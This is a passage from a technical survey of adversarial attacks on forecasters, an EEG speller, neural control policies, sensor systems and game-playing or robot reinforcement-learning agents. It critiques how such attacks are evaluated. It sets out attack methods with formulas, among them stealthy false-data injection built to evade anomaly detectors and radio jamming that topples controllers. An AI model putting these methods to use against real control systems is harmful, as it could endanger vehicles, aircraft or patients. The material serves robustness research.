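*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a rolling buffer of recent data. The victim model predicts household power use one step ahead and gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a set probability. The attacker acts when the interval is wide compared with recent ones. The paper describes these as moments of high confidence, but a wide interval normally indicates low confidence. The rule therefore seems to select volatile periods, when forecasts are poor even without an attack.

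They report errors up to 2.42 times the baseline while attacking fewer than 10% of steps, but they count the error only on the attacked steps. If the attack multiplies the root mean squared error by 2.42 on 10% of steps and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the error over the whole recording rises by about 22%. Which figure matters depends on whether the forecast's user is hurt by a few large misses or by the average error.

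### Time-series foundation models

*Time-series foundation models* are large forecasters trained on data from many fields and applied to new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them on eight datasets. Under white-box PGD, the error of one model, TimesFM, rose by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset.

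PGD raised the error of another model, TimeMoE, by much less, between 4% and 81%. But SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random directions and keeps those that help, did more damage than PGD to TimeMoE on all eight datasets. The model's gradients were therefore a poor guide for the attack, and the low PGD figures are not evidence of robustness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the gating mechanism, which routes each input through different parts of TimeMoE. UniTS held up best against SimBA, with an increase of at most 23%, but PGD raised its error by 146% on one dataset.

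These figures are averages over large perturbation budgets. Each value could change by at most ε times the variance of the input, with ε from 0.25 to 1. On a series with variance 1, the largest budget lets a value move by a full standard deviation, which is a large change. Variance also has squared units, so without prior rescaling, the size of the budget relative to the data would change if the data were converted from kilowatts to watts.

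The study also steered forecasts towards chosen shapes, such as a flipped or drifting version of the original. Changing the overall shape was easier than changing one short stretch. *Fre-CW* (2025) has a similar aim and uses a loss that compares the forecast with its target by frequency as well as by time. In the foundation-model study, the attacker sees a complete window before altering any of it. That would be realistic for someone who intercepts a request to a forecasting service, since the request contains the whole window, but not for someone who tampers with a sensor as it measures.

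### When predictions become inputs

Some forecasting models predict one step, then use that prediction as if it were a measurement to predict the next. This *autoregressive* forecasting falls between open-loop and closed-loop operation. The victim's outputs affect its later inputs, but no environment responds to them, and the recording still supplies the correct answers.

An experimenter can run such a model with *teacher forcing*, giving it the recorded value at every step regardless of what it predicted before, or in *free running*, feeding its own predictions back as input. If the model was trained with teacher forcing, its errors can compound in free running, as they do in imitation learning.

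The choice between teacher forcing and free running affects how an attack's error carries forward. If a forecaster multiplies the latest value by a constant a, and an attacker shifts the last measurement by ε, the first prediction is off by aε in both modes. Under teacher forcing, the next input is a fresh measurement, so the error disappears unless the attacker shifts that measurement too. In free running, each prediction becomes the next input, so the error is multiplied by a at every step and reaches a¹⁰ε at the tenth prediction.

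| | Teacher forcing, one measurement shifted | Teacher forcing, every measurement shifted | Free running, last measurement shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9ε | 0.35ε |
| a = 1.1 | 0 | 1.1ε | 2.59ε |

Free running can therefore make an attack look stronger, because errors carry over, or weaker, because the attacker has no new measurements to alter once the model stops reading them. Tests should use the mode in which people will run the forecaster. A model that predicts the next minute from a live meter, like the one Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked, always receives measured data, while an autoregressive day-ahead forecast has to run on its own predictions. The attacker should compute gradients in the same mode, because teacher forcing leaves out the path by which an early error reaches later predictions. A model that outputs all 96 future values at once, as in the experiments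 of Su and colleagues, has no such path.

Even free running is not enough if someone acts on the forecast. For example, a demand forecast that changes the price of electricity also changes the demand, so the recorded demand is no longer the correct answer.

### A speller with a person in the loop

A brain-computer speller lets a paralysed person type by looking at letters on a screen while electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG). In a *P300 speller*, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid of characters light up in random order. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a row or column containing the wanted character lights up, the brain produces a characteristic rise in voltage. A classifier uses this response to identify the row and column, and the speller types the character where they cross. With 15 repeats of each flash, one character takes 31.5 seconds.

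Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, used training recordings to compute a 350-millisecond perturbation that pushes the classifier towards detecting a response where there is none. The attacker adds it to the signal whenever the row or column containing the attacker's chosen character lights up. The attack is causal because the pattern is fixed in advance, but it requires the exact timing of the flashes. The classifier was a logistic regression on processed signals, not a neural network, but the same questions of timing and feedback would arise with a network.

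| P300 speller, 15 repeats | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct characters, no attack | 91% | 93% |
| Correct characters, random noise of equal energy | 92% | 91% |
| Correct characters under attack | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Attacker's character typed | 95.0% | 90.7% |

The random-noise control makes this a strong result for the recorded signals. A second type of speller, which identifies a letter by the frequency at which it flickers, needed a stricter control because random noise barely affected it. A plain sine wave at one of the flicker frequencies cut one user's accuracy from 80% to 48%, while the attack cut it to 3% and made the speller type the attacker's letter every time. Results varied widely between people. For another user, the attacker's letter appeared only 17% of the time, even though Zhang, Wu and colleagues had selected the eight of 35 users for whom the speller worked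 best.

None of these users saw what the attack typed, so the recordings don't show how they would have reacted. If the trials are independent, a 95% success rate per character gives a 77% chance of spelling a chosen five-letter word. But that calculation assumes that the user keeps concentrating on the intended letters after seeing a wrong one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues expect that a live user would most likely stop. For a patient with no other way to communicate, stopping could itself be harmful, because doctors might conclude that the patient cannot respond. A user might also try to delete the wrong letter, and frustration or surprise might change the EEG.

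### How far a recorded result reaches

The speller result holds without a live test for the first character, because the user cannot react to an error before it appears. In general, a causal attack that works on a recording can be relied on, for that victim and similar inputs, until an output first changes what the victim receives next. This covers the whole recording for a meter forecast that nobody acts on, but only one frame for a steering network. One wrong output may be all the attacker needs, as when a wheelchair drives off a kerb. For any longer attack, the live success rate could be higher or lower than the recorded one.

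A full-sequence attack on streaming input is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. A successful attack may be one that no real attacker could carry out. But an attacker who knows the whole sequence can also use any causal attack, so a victim that withstands a thorough full-sequence search should also withstand causal attacks with the same budget on the same recordings. The TimeMoE results show that the search has to include more than gradients before its failure is good evidence of robustness.

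## Testing on small control tasks

Small simulated control tasks let researchers observe how a victim recovers from an error, which a recording cannot show, without the delays and possible damage of trials on a real machine. Researchers know the equations of motion, can run thousands of rollouts with little computation, and can sometimes calculate the true worst case. Comparing a failed attack with that worst case helps them tell whether the victim is robust or the attack is weak, which is hard to do on a large system.

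### Three common tasks

| Task | State | Actions | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Angle and angular velocity | Motor torque from −2 to 2 | None in the standard version; only the return falls |
| CartPole | Position and velocity of a cart, angle and angular velocity of a pole hinged to it | Push the cart left or right | Pole leans more than 12°, or cart leaves its track |
| Collision avoidance | Distance, direction and relative heading of another aircraft | One of five turning instructions | Aircraft come within 500 feet |

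*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) gives the usual pendulum reward at each step as −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and a is the torque. A rollout lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. Over a rollout, perfect balance scores 0 and hanging motionless scores about −1,974. With the usual constants, gravity is stronger than the motor once a stationary pendulum leans more than about 24°. An attack that tips it further makes it fall, but the controller can swing it back up. In CartPole, however, the rollout ends when the pole passes its limit, so a brief attack can make the controller lose all its remaining reward.

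The name CartPole covers several tasks. Some versions replace the two pushes with a continuous force. Cyranka and colleagues use a swing-up version, in which the controller must raise the pole before balancing it and a large angle does not end the rollout. An attack's success rate on one version is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

The collision-avoidance networks come from ACAS Xu, a warning system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers trained the networks to reproduce a large lookup table of instructions, whereas most pendulum and CartPole controllers learn by trial and error.

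Even on these tasks, a controller with a good average return can still fail. Cyranka and colleagues trained controllers for the pendulum and the swing-up task, then searched for starting states from which the return stayed very low. They used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, to prove that the bad trajectories were real. Controllers with a high average return still had many such trajectories, and some repeated forever. These trajectories were more common with simple formulas fitted to a deep network than with the network itself. An attacker who can move the system onto one of these trajectories can then stop attacking, because the controller will keep it there.

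### Searching for a violation

Search is the most widely applicable method for finding a worst case. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) starts from a written requirement, such as "the pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35". It gives each simulated run a *robustness value*, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The magnitude of the value is the run's distance from the boundary between meeting and breaking the requirement.

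Their search changes a disturbance w(t) that acts on the system. It first simulates a run and finds the time t\* at which the run comes closest to breaking the requirement, along with the nearest violating point z\*. It then approximates the whole loop, controller included, by a linear system with matrices A(t) and B(t) along the run, and solves an equation backwards from t\*:

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \lambda(t^*) = x(t^*) - z^*$$

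The vector λ(t) measures how a small change in the state at time t would affect the final distance to z\*. Its entries for the controller's memory start at zero because the requirement doesn't involve them. The search adds −hB(t)ᵀλ(t) to the disturbance, where h is a step size, then clips the result to the permitted range and simulates again. The method resembles gradient attacks on an unrolled recurrent network, but here the gradient also passes through the physical system, so it accounts for the controller's later corrections.

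Like PGD, this search can stop at a poor local optimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combined it with random sampling. They ran the gradient search whenever 50 samples in a row brought no improvement. Their main test was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay within the band given above.

| Search method | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations |
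|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. The gradient search also failed on its own. Starting from three constant inputs, it lowered the robustness value from about 0.2 to about 0.0003, but never below zero.

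The violations were tiny. With random sampling and gradient search, the lowest robustness value averaged −0.0018, so the pressure left a band 0.5 wide by less than 0.002 on average. The search stops at its first violation, so it can show that the requirement can be broken but not how badly. If it finds nothing, a violation may still exist.

### The smallest noise that causes a failure

When the victim chooses between a few actions, it is possible to determine exactly how much noise an attacker must add to the sensor readings to make the system fail from a given starting state. A trajectory's noise level is the largest perturbation at any of its steps, as a percentage of each sensor's range.

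The method builds a tree of possible futures. Each node is a state of the system, and each branch is an action the network might take there. One branch at each node needs no noise, because it is the action the network would choose anyway. For each of the others, a verification program calculates the smallest change in the readings that would make the network choose that action. The search always expands the branch with the lowest noise level. When it first reaches a failure, it has already explored every trajectory with a lower noise level, so no smaller amount of noise can cause a failure within the permitted number of steps. If the researcher stops the search early, the level reached so far is still a valid lower limit on the noise needed to cause a failure.

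Each calculation on the network here is open-loop, because it covers a single reading and a single action. The result still holds for the closed loop, because the search repeats the calculation at every state the attack could reach and uses known dynamics to get from one state to the next. A recording doesn't provide all the reachable states or the dynamics that connect them.

On one CartPole network, the smallest sufficient noise was 1.6% of the sensor range. Three existing attacks, tried 50 times at each noise level, can be graded against that figure:

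| Attack | First success | Success in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Search for the most critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| PGD when the victim strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |

A tester using only the PGD attack would have concluded that the network tolerated about nine times as much noise as it did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PGD attack and the critical-step search, because their designers wanted to limit the number of perturbed steps rather than the amount of noise. These two methods perturbed about eight steps, while the trained adversary perturbed all 15. But some of the exact trajectories needed noise at only six steps, so attacking few steps doesn't require such large perturbations.

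On the collision-avoidance networks, noise of 0.63% of the sensor range could cause a collision. The search ran backwards from collision states because there are far fewer of them than safe starting states. The networks were most sensitive to errors in the direction of the other aircraft, where errors of at most 4.96° could lead to a collision even with every other reading correct. Most of the collision trajectories needed noise at more than three quarters of their steps. No single-step perturbation caused a failure in any of the systems tested, which suggests that these controllers could correct one wrong action but not a series of them.

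The guarantee applies only to short trajectories and to the exact network tested. The CartPole trajectories were limited to 15 steps, or about 0.3 seconds at the usual step length, and a longer attack might succeed with less noise. In a formation-flying task, noise calculated for a controller with 16 possible actions brought the aircraft closer together under a continuous version of the controller, but caused no collisions.

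### A limit on every possible attack

A certificate gives a limit that no attack within the budget can exceed, however long it lasts. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, calculated one for a CartPole network with a continuous output. They first split the network's action into a linear part that stabilises the pole and a remainder, π₀. They then looked for a range of readings that the system could never leave:

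1. Assume that no reading exceeds some limit y_ref.
2. Use a verification program to find ū₀, the largest value the remainder can take for any reading within that limit.
3. Calculate how far actions of that size, together with the attack, could push the readings.
4. If the result is within y_ref, stop. Otherwise, raise y_ref to just above the result and repeat.

The third step uses the formula

$$\bar{y} = \sum_{t}|\Phi_{yw}[t]|\;\bar{w} \;+\; \sum_{t}|\Phi_{yu}[t]|\;\bar{u}_0$$

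Here w̄ is the largest permitted perturbation, and Φ[t] is the change in the reading t steps after a unit of perturbation or action. The absolute values give the total when every contribution pushes in the same direction, like the geometric series in the scalar example. If the procedure stops successfully, the readings can't leave the range, because as long as they have stayed inside it, the actions are too small to push the next reading out. The procedure fails if the limit grows past what the user considers safe.

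An older method describes the network by a single number, the largest ratio of output size to input size. On a linearised CartPole, that method certified perturbations of up to 0.014° in the angle reading. With a permitted lean of 0.7°, the new procedure certified perturbations 5.3 times larger, or about 0.074°.

Wang and colleagues also designed an attack from the same model. To push the pole as far as possible at time T, the attacker sets each perturbation to its full size and chooses its sign so that all the effects add up at T:

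$$w[t] = \bar{w}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\Phi_{xw}[T-t]\big)$$

The attacker computes the whole sequence of perturbations before the run and doesn't need to observe the pole. With perturbations of 0.07°, a million steps of random noise moved the pole by at most 0.073°, while the designed attack moved it by 0.44° within 2,500 steps. The signs of its perturbations follow the loop's natural oscillation and build up a resonance, which random noise rarely does. A better attack may exist because the formula omits the remainder π₀, but the certificate rules out more than 0.7° at this budget. The worst case therefore lies between 0.44° and 0.7°. All these angles are far below 12°, the usual failure threshold in CartPole.

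Wang and colleagues had to change how they trained their networks before they could certify them. They observed that many networks with a perfect score over an ordinary rollout became unstable in a longer one. A perfect clean score over a fixed number of steps therefore doesn't mean that the controller is stable, and an attack on an unstable controller may only hasten a failure that would have happened without it.

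### Attacks that must also evade a detector

Many control systems check their sensors. A *state estimator* predicts the next reading from the current estimate and the last action, and an *anomaly detector* raises an alarm if the real reading differs too much from the prediction. For a difference z_t, a common detector computes

$$g_t = z_t^{\top} S^{-1} z_t$$

where S is the covariance of z_t in normal operation, and raises an alarm when g_t exceeds a threshold. A *stealthy* attack does its damage without raising the alarm rate. The detector thus takes the place of the size limit ε, and a perturbation can become very large as long as each false reading looks plausible.

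Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how this works when the system is linear. The state x follows x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_{t−1} plus noise, and the sensors measure Cx plus noise. An attacker who controls all the sensors replaces the true reading with the estimator's own prediction plus some artificial noise φ_t:

$$y_t^{\text{false}} = C\big(A\hat{x}_{t-1} + Bu_{t-1}\big) + \varphi_t$$

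The detector then receives only φ_t, which the attacker has made no larger than ordinary noise. The gap Δ between the true and the estimated state follows

$$\Delta_t = A\,\Delta_{t-1} + w_t - L\varphi_t$$

where w_t is natural disturbance and L is the estimator's gain. No term in this equation corrects the gap. The controller steers an imaginary system that behaves normally, while errors in the real one develop as if nobody were controlling them. If A is unstable, as in the scalar example, the gap grows without limit. If A is stable, old errors fade and the damage stays limited.

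For linear systems with this kind of estimator, stealthy attacks can therefore cause unlimited error only if the system is unstable without control. If the attacker controls all the sensors, this instability is also sufficient. If the attacker controls only some, there must also be at least one growing motion that none of the other sensors respond to.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, extended the result to nonlinear systems. They proved that a system is vulnerable to stealthy attacks that cause large deviations if it meets two conditions. First, with the controller running, any two runs that start in different states but receive the same disturbances must converge exponentially fast. Second, without feedback, every state must have others arbitrarily close to it from which the system eventually moves arbitrarily far away.

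The first condition helps the attacker, even though it sounds like a protection. The false readings describe an imaginary run that starts slightly away from the real one. Good control brings this imaginary run back to normal behaviour, so the readings soon look ordinary while the difference between the imaginary and the real system keeps growing. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) calls an attack stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. To achieve this, the attacker must control all the sensors and know the system's equations, its current state and the control input. Less accurate knowledge makes the attack easier to detect. For nonlinear systems, the theorem shows that the conditions are sufficient but doesn't show that they are necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable.

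### Stealthy attacks on a pendulum, a car and a drone

Khazraei and colleagues trained neural networks to produce such attacks without the system's equations. The controllers under attack were conventional ones, not neural networks. One attacking network took the sensor readings and the estimator's last output as input. Another took only the sensor readings and kept its own memory. Training rewarded a large estimation error and penalised a large detector value g_t, summed over the steps of a simulated run.

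For the pendulum, the attacks' success depended on the length of these training runs. After training on 50-step runs, neither network succeeded in any of 100 trials. With 150-step runs, both always pushed the pendulum past 90°, and with 170-step runs, both always turned it upside down. A stealthy attack has to start small and grow, so short training runs end before the damage occurs. An attack based on a linear approximation always reached 22.5°, but reached 45° in only 14% of trials and 60° in none. At large angles, the approximation was poor and the detector flagged the attack.

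An "undetected" attack here can still raise alarms, but no more than a normal run does. The detector's threshold gave a false alarm on 1% of normal steps, so if false alarms are independent, about 82% of normal 170-step runs contain at least one. An operator who investigated every alarm might therefore still find the attack by luck.

The car drove at 25 metres per second, and the attacker altered only the readings of its sideways position and heading. After training on 700 steps, both networks always moved the car 10 metres from the centre of its lane. Khazraei and colleagues also tried attacks in the driving simulator CARLA, altering only the satellite position readings. They trained the networks on a simple path with 100 readings per second, then tested them on other routes and at 120 readings per second. The car hit other vehicles or fixed objects, and in the runs they show, the detector's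 signal jumped only on impact. These results suggest that the attacks transfer to new routes and sensor rates, but don't show whether they transfer to a different car or controller.

The drone was harder to attack. It has 12 state variables, and it had to hover at a height of 10 metres. Even with 800 training steps and control of all the measured states, the network that could read the estimator's output produced an estimation error of 9 in only 53% of trials, and the network with its own memory did so in 43%. The first network pushed the drone at least 8 metres along one horizontal axis in 45% of trials, but never as far as 3 metres along the other. A quadrotor is roughly symmetrical, so this difference may come more from how the attack was trained than from the drone.

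### A worked case: jamming a pole balancer

An attacker can also make a controller fail without changing any reading. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the attacker jams the radio link between the controller and the motor. While the link is jammed, the motor keeps applying the last command it received. The attacker's budget is jamming time, which is proportional to energy for a transmitter of constant power.

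One CartPole victim was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller without a neural network, which sent a command every 0.04 seconds. The other three were neural networks that had learned to communicate as little as possible, choosing both a command and the time until the next one. The learned attacker observed the state and chose how long to jam, from zero to eight steps of 0.04 seconds each. Its reward rose when the system moved away from balance, fell with the amount of recent jamming, and included a bonus of 100 for a crash.

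Haroon and colleagues compared the learned attacker with two simple ones. The periodic attacker jammed for four steps at every other decision, regardless of the state. The greedy attacker predicted one step ahead and jammed for as long as it could whenever the system was about to move away from balance. The table gives the average jamming time, in seconds, for runs that ended in a crash. For the learned attacker, it also gives the standard deviation over three training runs.

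| Victim, with average time between commands | Learned | Periodic | Greedy | Falls without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, 0.040 s | 0.876 ± 0.033 | No crashes | 0.889 | 0% |
| Network, 0.087 s | 0.545 ± 0.188 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0% |
| Network, 0.201 s | 0.320 ± 0.000 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 31% |
| Network, 0.316 s | 0.396 ± 0.014 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0% |

The learned attacker has the lowest figure in every row, but its lead is convincing only in the last. Against the LQR controller, it beats greedy jamming by 0.013 seconds, which is less than the variation between training runs. Its lead over periodic jamming in the second row is also smaller than that variation. The third victim falls without any attack in 31% of runs, so some of its crashes under jamming may not be due to the jamming. Those runs could also lower the average, because a pole that was about to fall needs little jamming.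 The attacked runs were much shorter than the clean ones, so a fairer baseline would be the share of clean runs in which the pole falls within about the first second.

In the last row, the learned attacker needs 35% less jamming time than the periodic one and 56% less than the greedy one to make the pole fall. The learned attacker jammed for about 52% of each run, the periodic one for 49% and the greedy one for 99%. Dividing each jamming time by its share of the run gives a rough time until the pole falls, which is 0.76 seconds for the learned attacker, 1.24 for the periodic one and 0.92 for the greedy one. The learned attacker is best on both measures, but periodic jamming uses less energy than greedy jamming and takes longer, so the better of these two simple methods depends on whether the attacker is short of energy or time.

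The average also leaves out runs in which the attack failed. On the pendulum version of the test, periodic jamming of the LQR controller took 1.4 seconds per crash, close to the learned attacker's 1.136, but it caused a crash in only 3% of runs, while the learned attacker did so in 100%. On a simulated drone, the learned attacker needed less than half as much jamming as either simple method against LQR, but much more than periodic jamming against two of the networks.

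Haroon and colleagues also calculated how little jamming could ever be enough. Let V measure the distance from balance, with V₀ at the start and V_crit at the edge of the safe region. If one jammed step can multiply V by at most G², the number of jammed steps N must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G}$$

For CartPole, G is 1.23 and log(V_crit/V₀) is 1.02, so at least 3 steps, or 0.12 seconds, are necessary. Against the LQR controller, a single block of jamming from the start needed 30 steps to cause a crash in 95% of runs, and the learned attacker needed 35. The 3-step bound is too far below these results to show how close either attack is to the best possible one. The formula also assumes a linear system and a motor that holds the command for a balanced pole. A motor stuck on a strong push could bring the pole down sooner, so 3 steps is not a strict minimum for the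 simulated task.

### What small tasks leave out

Exact methods work here because the tasks are small. Over 15 steps, CartPole's two actions allow at most 32,768 action sequences, while the formation-flying controller's 16 actions allow about 10¹⁸. The search skips most of these sequences, but not enough to cover a rollout of several hundred steps.

None of these victims works from a camera image. A CartPole controller reads four numbers, and an attacker who may change the angle reading by 1° can make the pole appear at most 1° from its true position. Small changes to 30,000 pixel values don't limit the apparent angle in this way, and could make a network respond as if the pole were leaning the other way. To calculate a worst case, a researcher would also need to know what image the camera would record in every state the attack could reach.

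Most of the victims have no memory either, because the current state contains everything they need. Wang and colleagues' certificate can cover a fixed number of past readings by adding them to the state, but it cannot cover a recurrent network. Yaghoubi and Fainekos attacked a recurrent controller with six memory values, but their search was not guaranteed to find the worst case. A victim that remembers a false reading for hundreds of steps could fail long after a 15-step search has ended.

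The environments are simple too. A pole-balancing task has no other road users to react to the controller and no instructions to misinterpret, and the controller can fail in only one or two ways. These tasks therefore can't be used to test attacks that work by provoking another driver or by leading the victim into a part of the environment it has never encountered.

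## Testing on games and simulated robots

Video games and simulated robots add features that small control tasks lack, such as image inputs, rollouts of a thousand steps or more, and opponents that react to the victim. Researchers can rarely calculate the true worst case in these environments, although they can for CartPole. They have to estimate it with the best attacker they can build, so a victim's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attacker.

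### Atari games and the first attacks during play

Huang and colleagues attacked networks playing four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each network's input was the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Each network was trained with DQN, TRPO or A3C. DQN learns to predict the return from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, while TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly.

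FGSM needs a correct label to push the network away from, and game frames have no labels. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the victim's preferred action as correct. For DQN, which always picks a single action, they converted the predictions into probabilities to get a usable gradient, but only while computing the attack.

In many cases, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the average return over ten rollouts by half or more. One brightness level of an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on this scale, so rounding to 8 bits would remove the perturbation. The attacker would have to change the numbers after the software converts the image, which someone who can only alter the screen or the video signal can't do.

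Huang and colleagues also tried a budget that limits the sum of all the changes instead of each one. With 28,224 input values and an ε of 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. At the same ε, this attack did the most damage. In one Pong example, the attack made a fake ball appear below the real one, and the victim missed the real ball. DQN networks were generally the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on a different network for the same game also worked, but less well, especially if that network was trained with a different algorithm.

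### What an attack on each frame can miss

These attacks push the victim away from its preferred action without considering what happens next. For example, a victim might reach a fork with three routes, facing an attacker whose budget is large enough to make it take any route and any later step. One route is a bridge, where a single wrong step ends the rollout with no reward, while wrong steps on the other two routes do not reduce the reward.

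| Route | Return if the attack stops at the fork | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| Road, the victim's choice | 10 | 10 |
| Bridge | 9 | 0 |
| Field | 6 | 6 |

A myopic attack sends the victim to the bridge or the field, whichever wrong turn raises its loss more. An attacker who knows the values in the middle column chooses the field and reduces the return to 6. An attacker who plans to keep attacking chooses the bridge, even though it looks less harmful at the fork, and reduces the return to 0. The myopic attack might also reduce the return to 0, but only by luck.

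A gradient attack can also fail because the victim's gradients don't reliably point toward inputs that cause errors, as with the forecaster TimeMoE. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding each correct label, much as a game-playing network learns from its score. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training. The reward-trained networks had smaller gradients that changed direction erratically, which hampered PGD, but perturbed images computed on ordinary networks still fooled them. This experiment has no rollouts because a classifier acts only once, but it gives a reason to doubt that a game-playing network is robust just because a gradient attack on it failed.

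### The attacker's decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose bound on the loss of return appeared earlier, gave this kind of attack its usual formal description in 2020, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, h(s), within the budget:

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(\cdot \mid h(s_t)\big), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|h(s)-s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

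Here π is the victim's policy and P gives the probabilities of the next state. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state, and the attack affects them only through the victim's action.

If the victim is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the false state and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation for the worst case:

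$$Q_{wc}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} Q_{wc}(s',a')\Big]$$

The set A_adv(s′) contains every action that a permitted perturbation can make the victim take in the next state s′. The minimum applies at every later step, so the equation gives the right-hand column of the table. An ordinary value estimate uses the victim's own choice instead of the minimum and gives the middle column.

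### From random noise to trained adversaries

Random noise within the budget is the weakest attack, and myopic FGSM and PGD are the next weakest. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) added a rule for when to attack. The attacker perturbs a frame only when the gap between the victim's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that the choice of action matters more when the victim has a strong preference. On five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the frames this way did about as much damage as attacking all of them. Like the similar attack on CartPole, this method reduces the number of attacked frames, not the size of the perturbation.

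A more informed attacker uses an estimate of the return. *Robust SARSA*, also from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, learns from the victim's behaviour how much return follows each action in each state, then searches for the perturbation that makes the victim take the action with the lowest estimate. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar attack with a single step:

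$$x' = x - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\, q\big(\bar{x}, \mu(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\, q\big(\bar{x}, \mu(x)\big)\big\|_2}$$

Here x is the victim's reading, μ(x) is its action, q is the estimated return and η is the step size. The calculation holds the barred x fixed, so the gradient measures only how the reading changes the action and how the action changes the return. An estimate learned from unattacked behaviour still corresponds to the middle column of the table, because it gives the return expected if the victim acts normally afterwards.

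Trained adversaries do not rely on that assumption. In *SA-RL*, the adversary is a second network that takes the true state as input and outputs the perturbation. This becomes difficult with images, because the network has to output thousands of pixel changes at every step. In *PA-AD*, the learned part outputs only the direction in which to push the victim's action, and a gradient calculation finds the perturbation that does so. For a simulated robot with six motors, the learned part outputs six numbers, however large the input is.

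### Current practice on simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose standard tasks reward simple jointed robots for moving forward. Andam and colleagues used three of these tasks: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; Hopper, which has one leg; and Walker2d, which has two. The limit on each change to the observed state was 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

The eight training methods tested on each robot all use *regularisation*, which adds a term to the training objective to make the victim less sensitive to perturbations. SA penalises changes in the action probabilities, Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the usual loss, and WocaR-RL favours actions with a high estimated worst-case return. The RaC methods treat robustness as a constraint and adjust the weight of the added term during training.

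Each of the 24 victims faced 2,328 attackers: 432 using Robust SARSA, 600 using SA-RL and 1,296 using PA-AD, all with different settings or random seeds. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Every attacker ran for 1,000 rollouts. The table gives the returns of five victims.

| Victim | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
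| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| Hopper, SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

The Walker2d victim agent loses 30% of its return under the SA-RL attack, 40% under Robust SARSA and 64% under PA-AD, so testing with SA-RL alone would show less than half of the largest loss.

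No attack is always the strongest. Robust SARSA produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 victims, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three, although many of the differences are tiny. In theory, a trained adversary can do at least as much damage as one guided by an ordinary value estimate, but training can produce a poor attacker. A thorough test therefore needs several kinds of attack, each with many settings.

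The HalfCheetah rows for Radial and RaC-Radial also show why the clean baseline matters. Under attack, Radial loses less than 1% of its return, while RaC-Radial loses up to 37%. But Radial's return is much lower without an attack, and RaC-Radial still has the higher return under two of the three attacks. The better choice depends on how often the user expects attacks and how strong they are likely to be.

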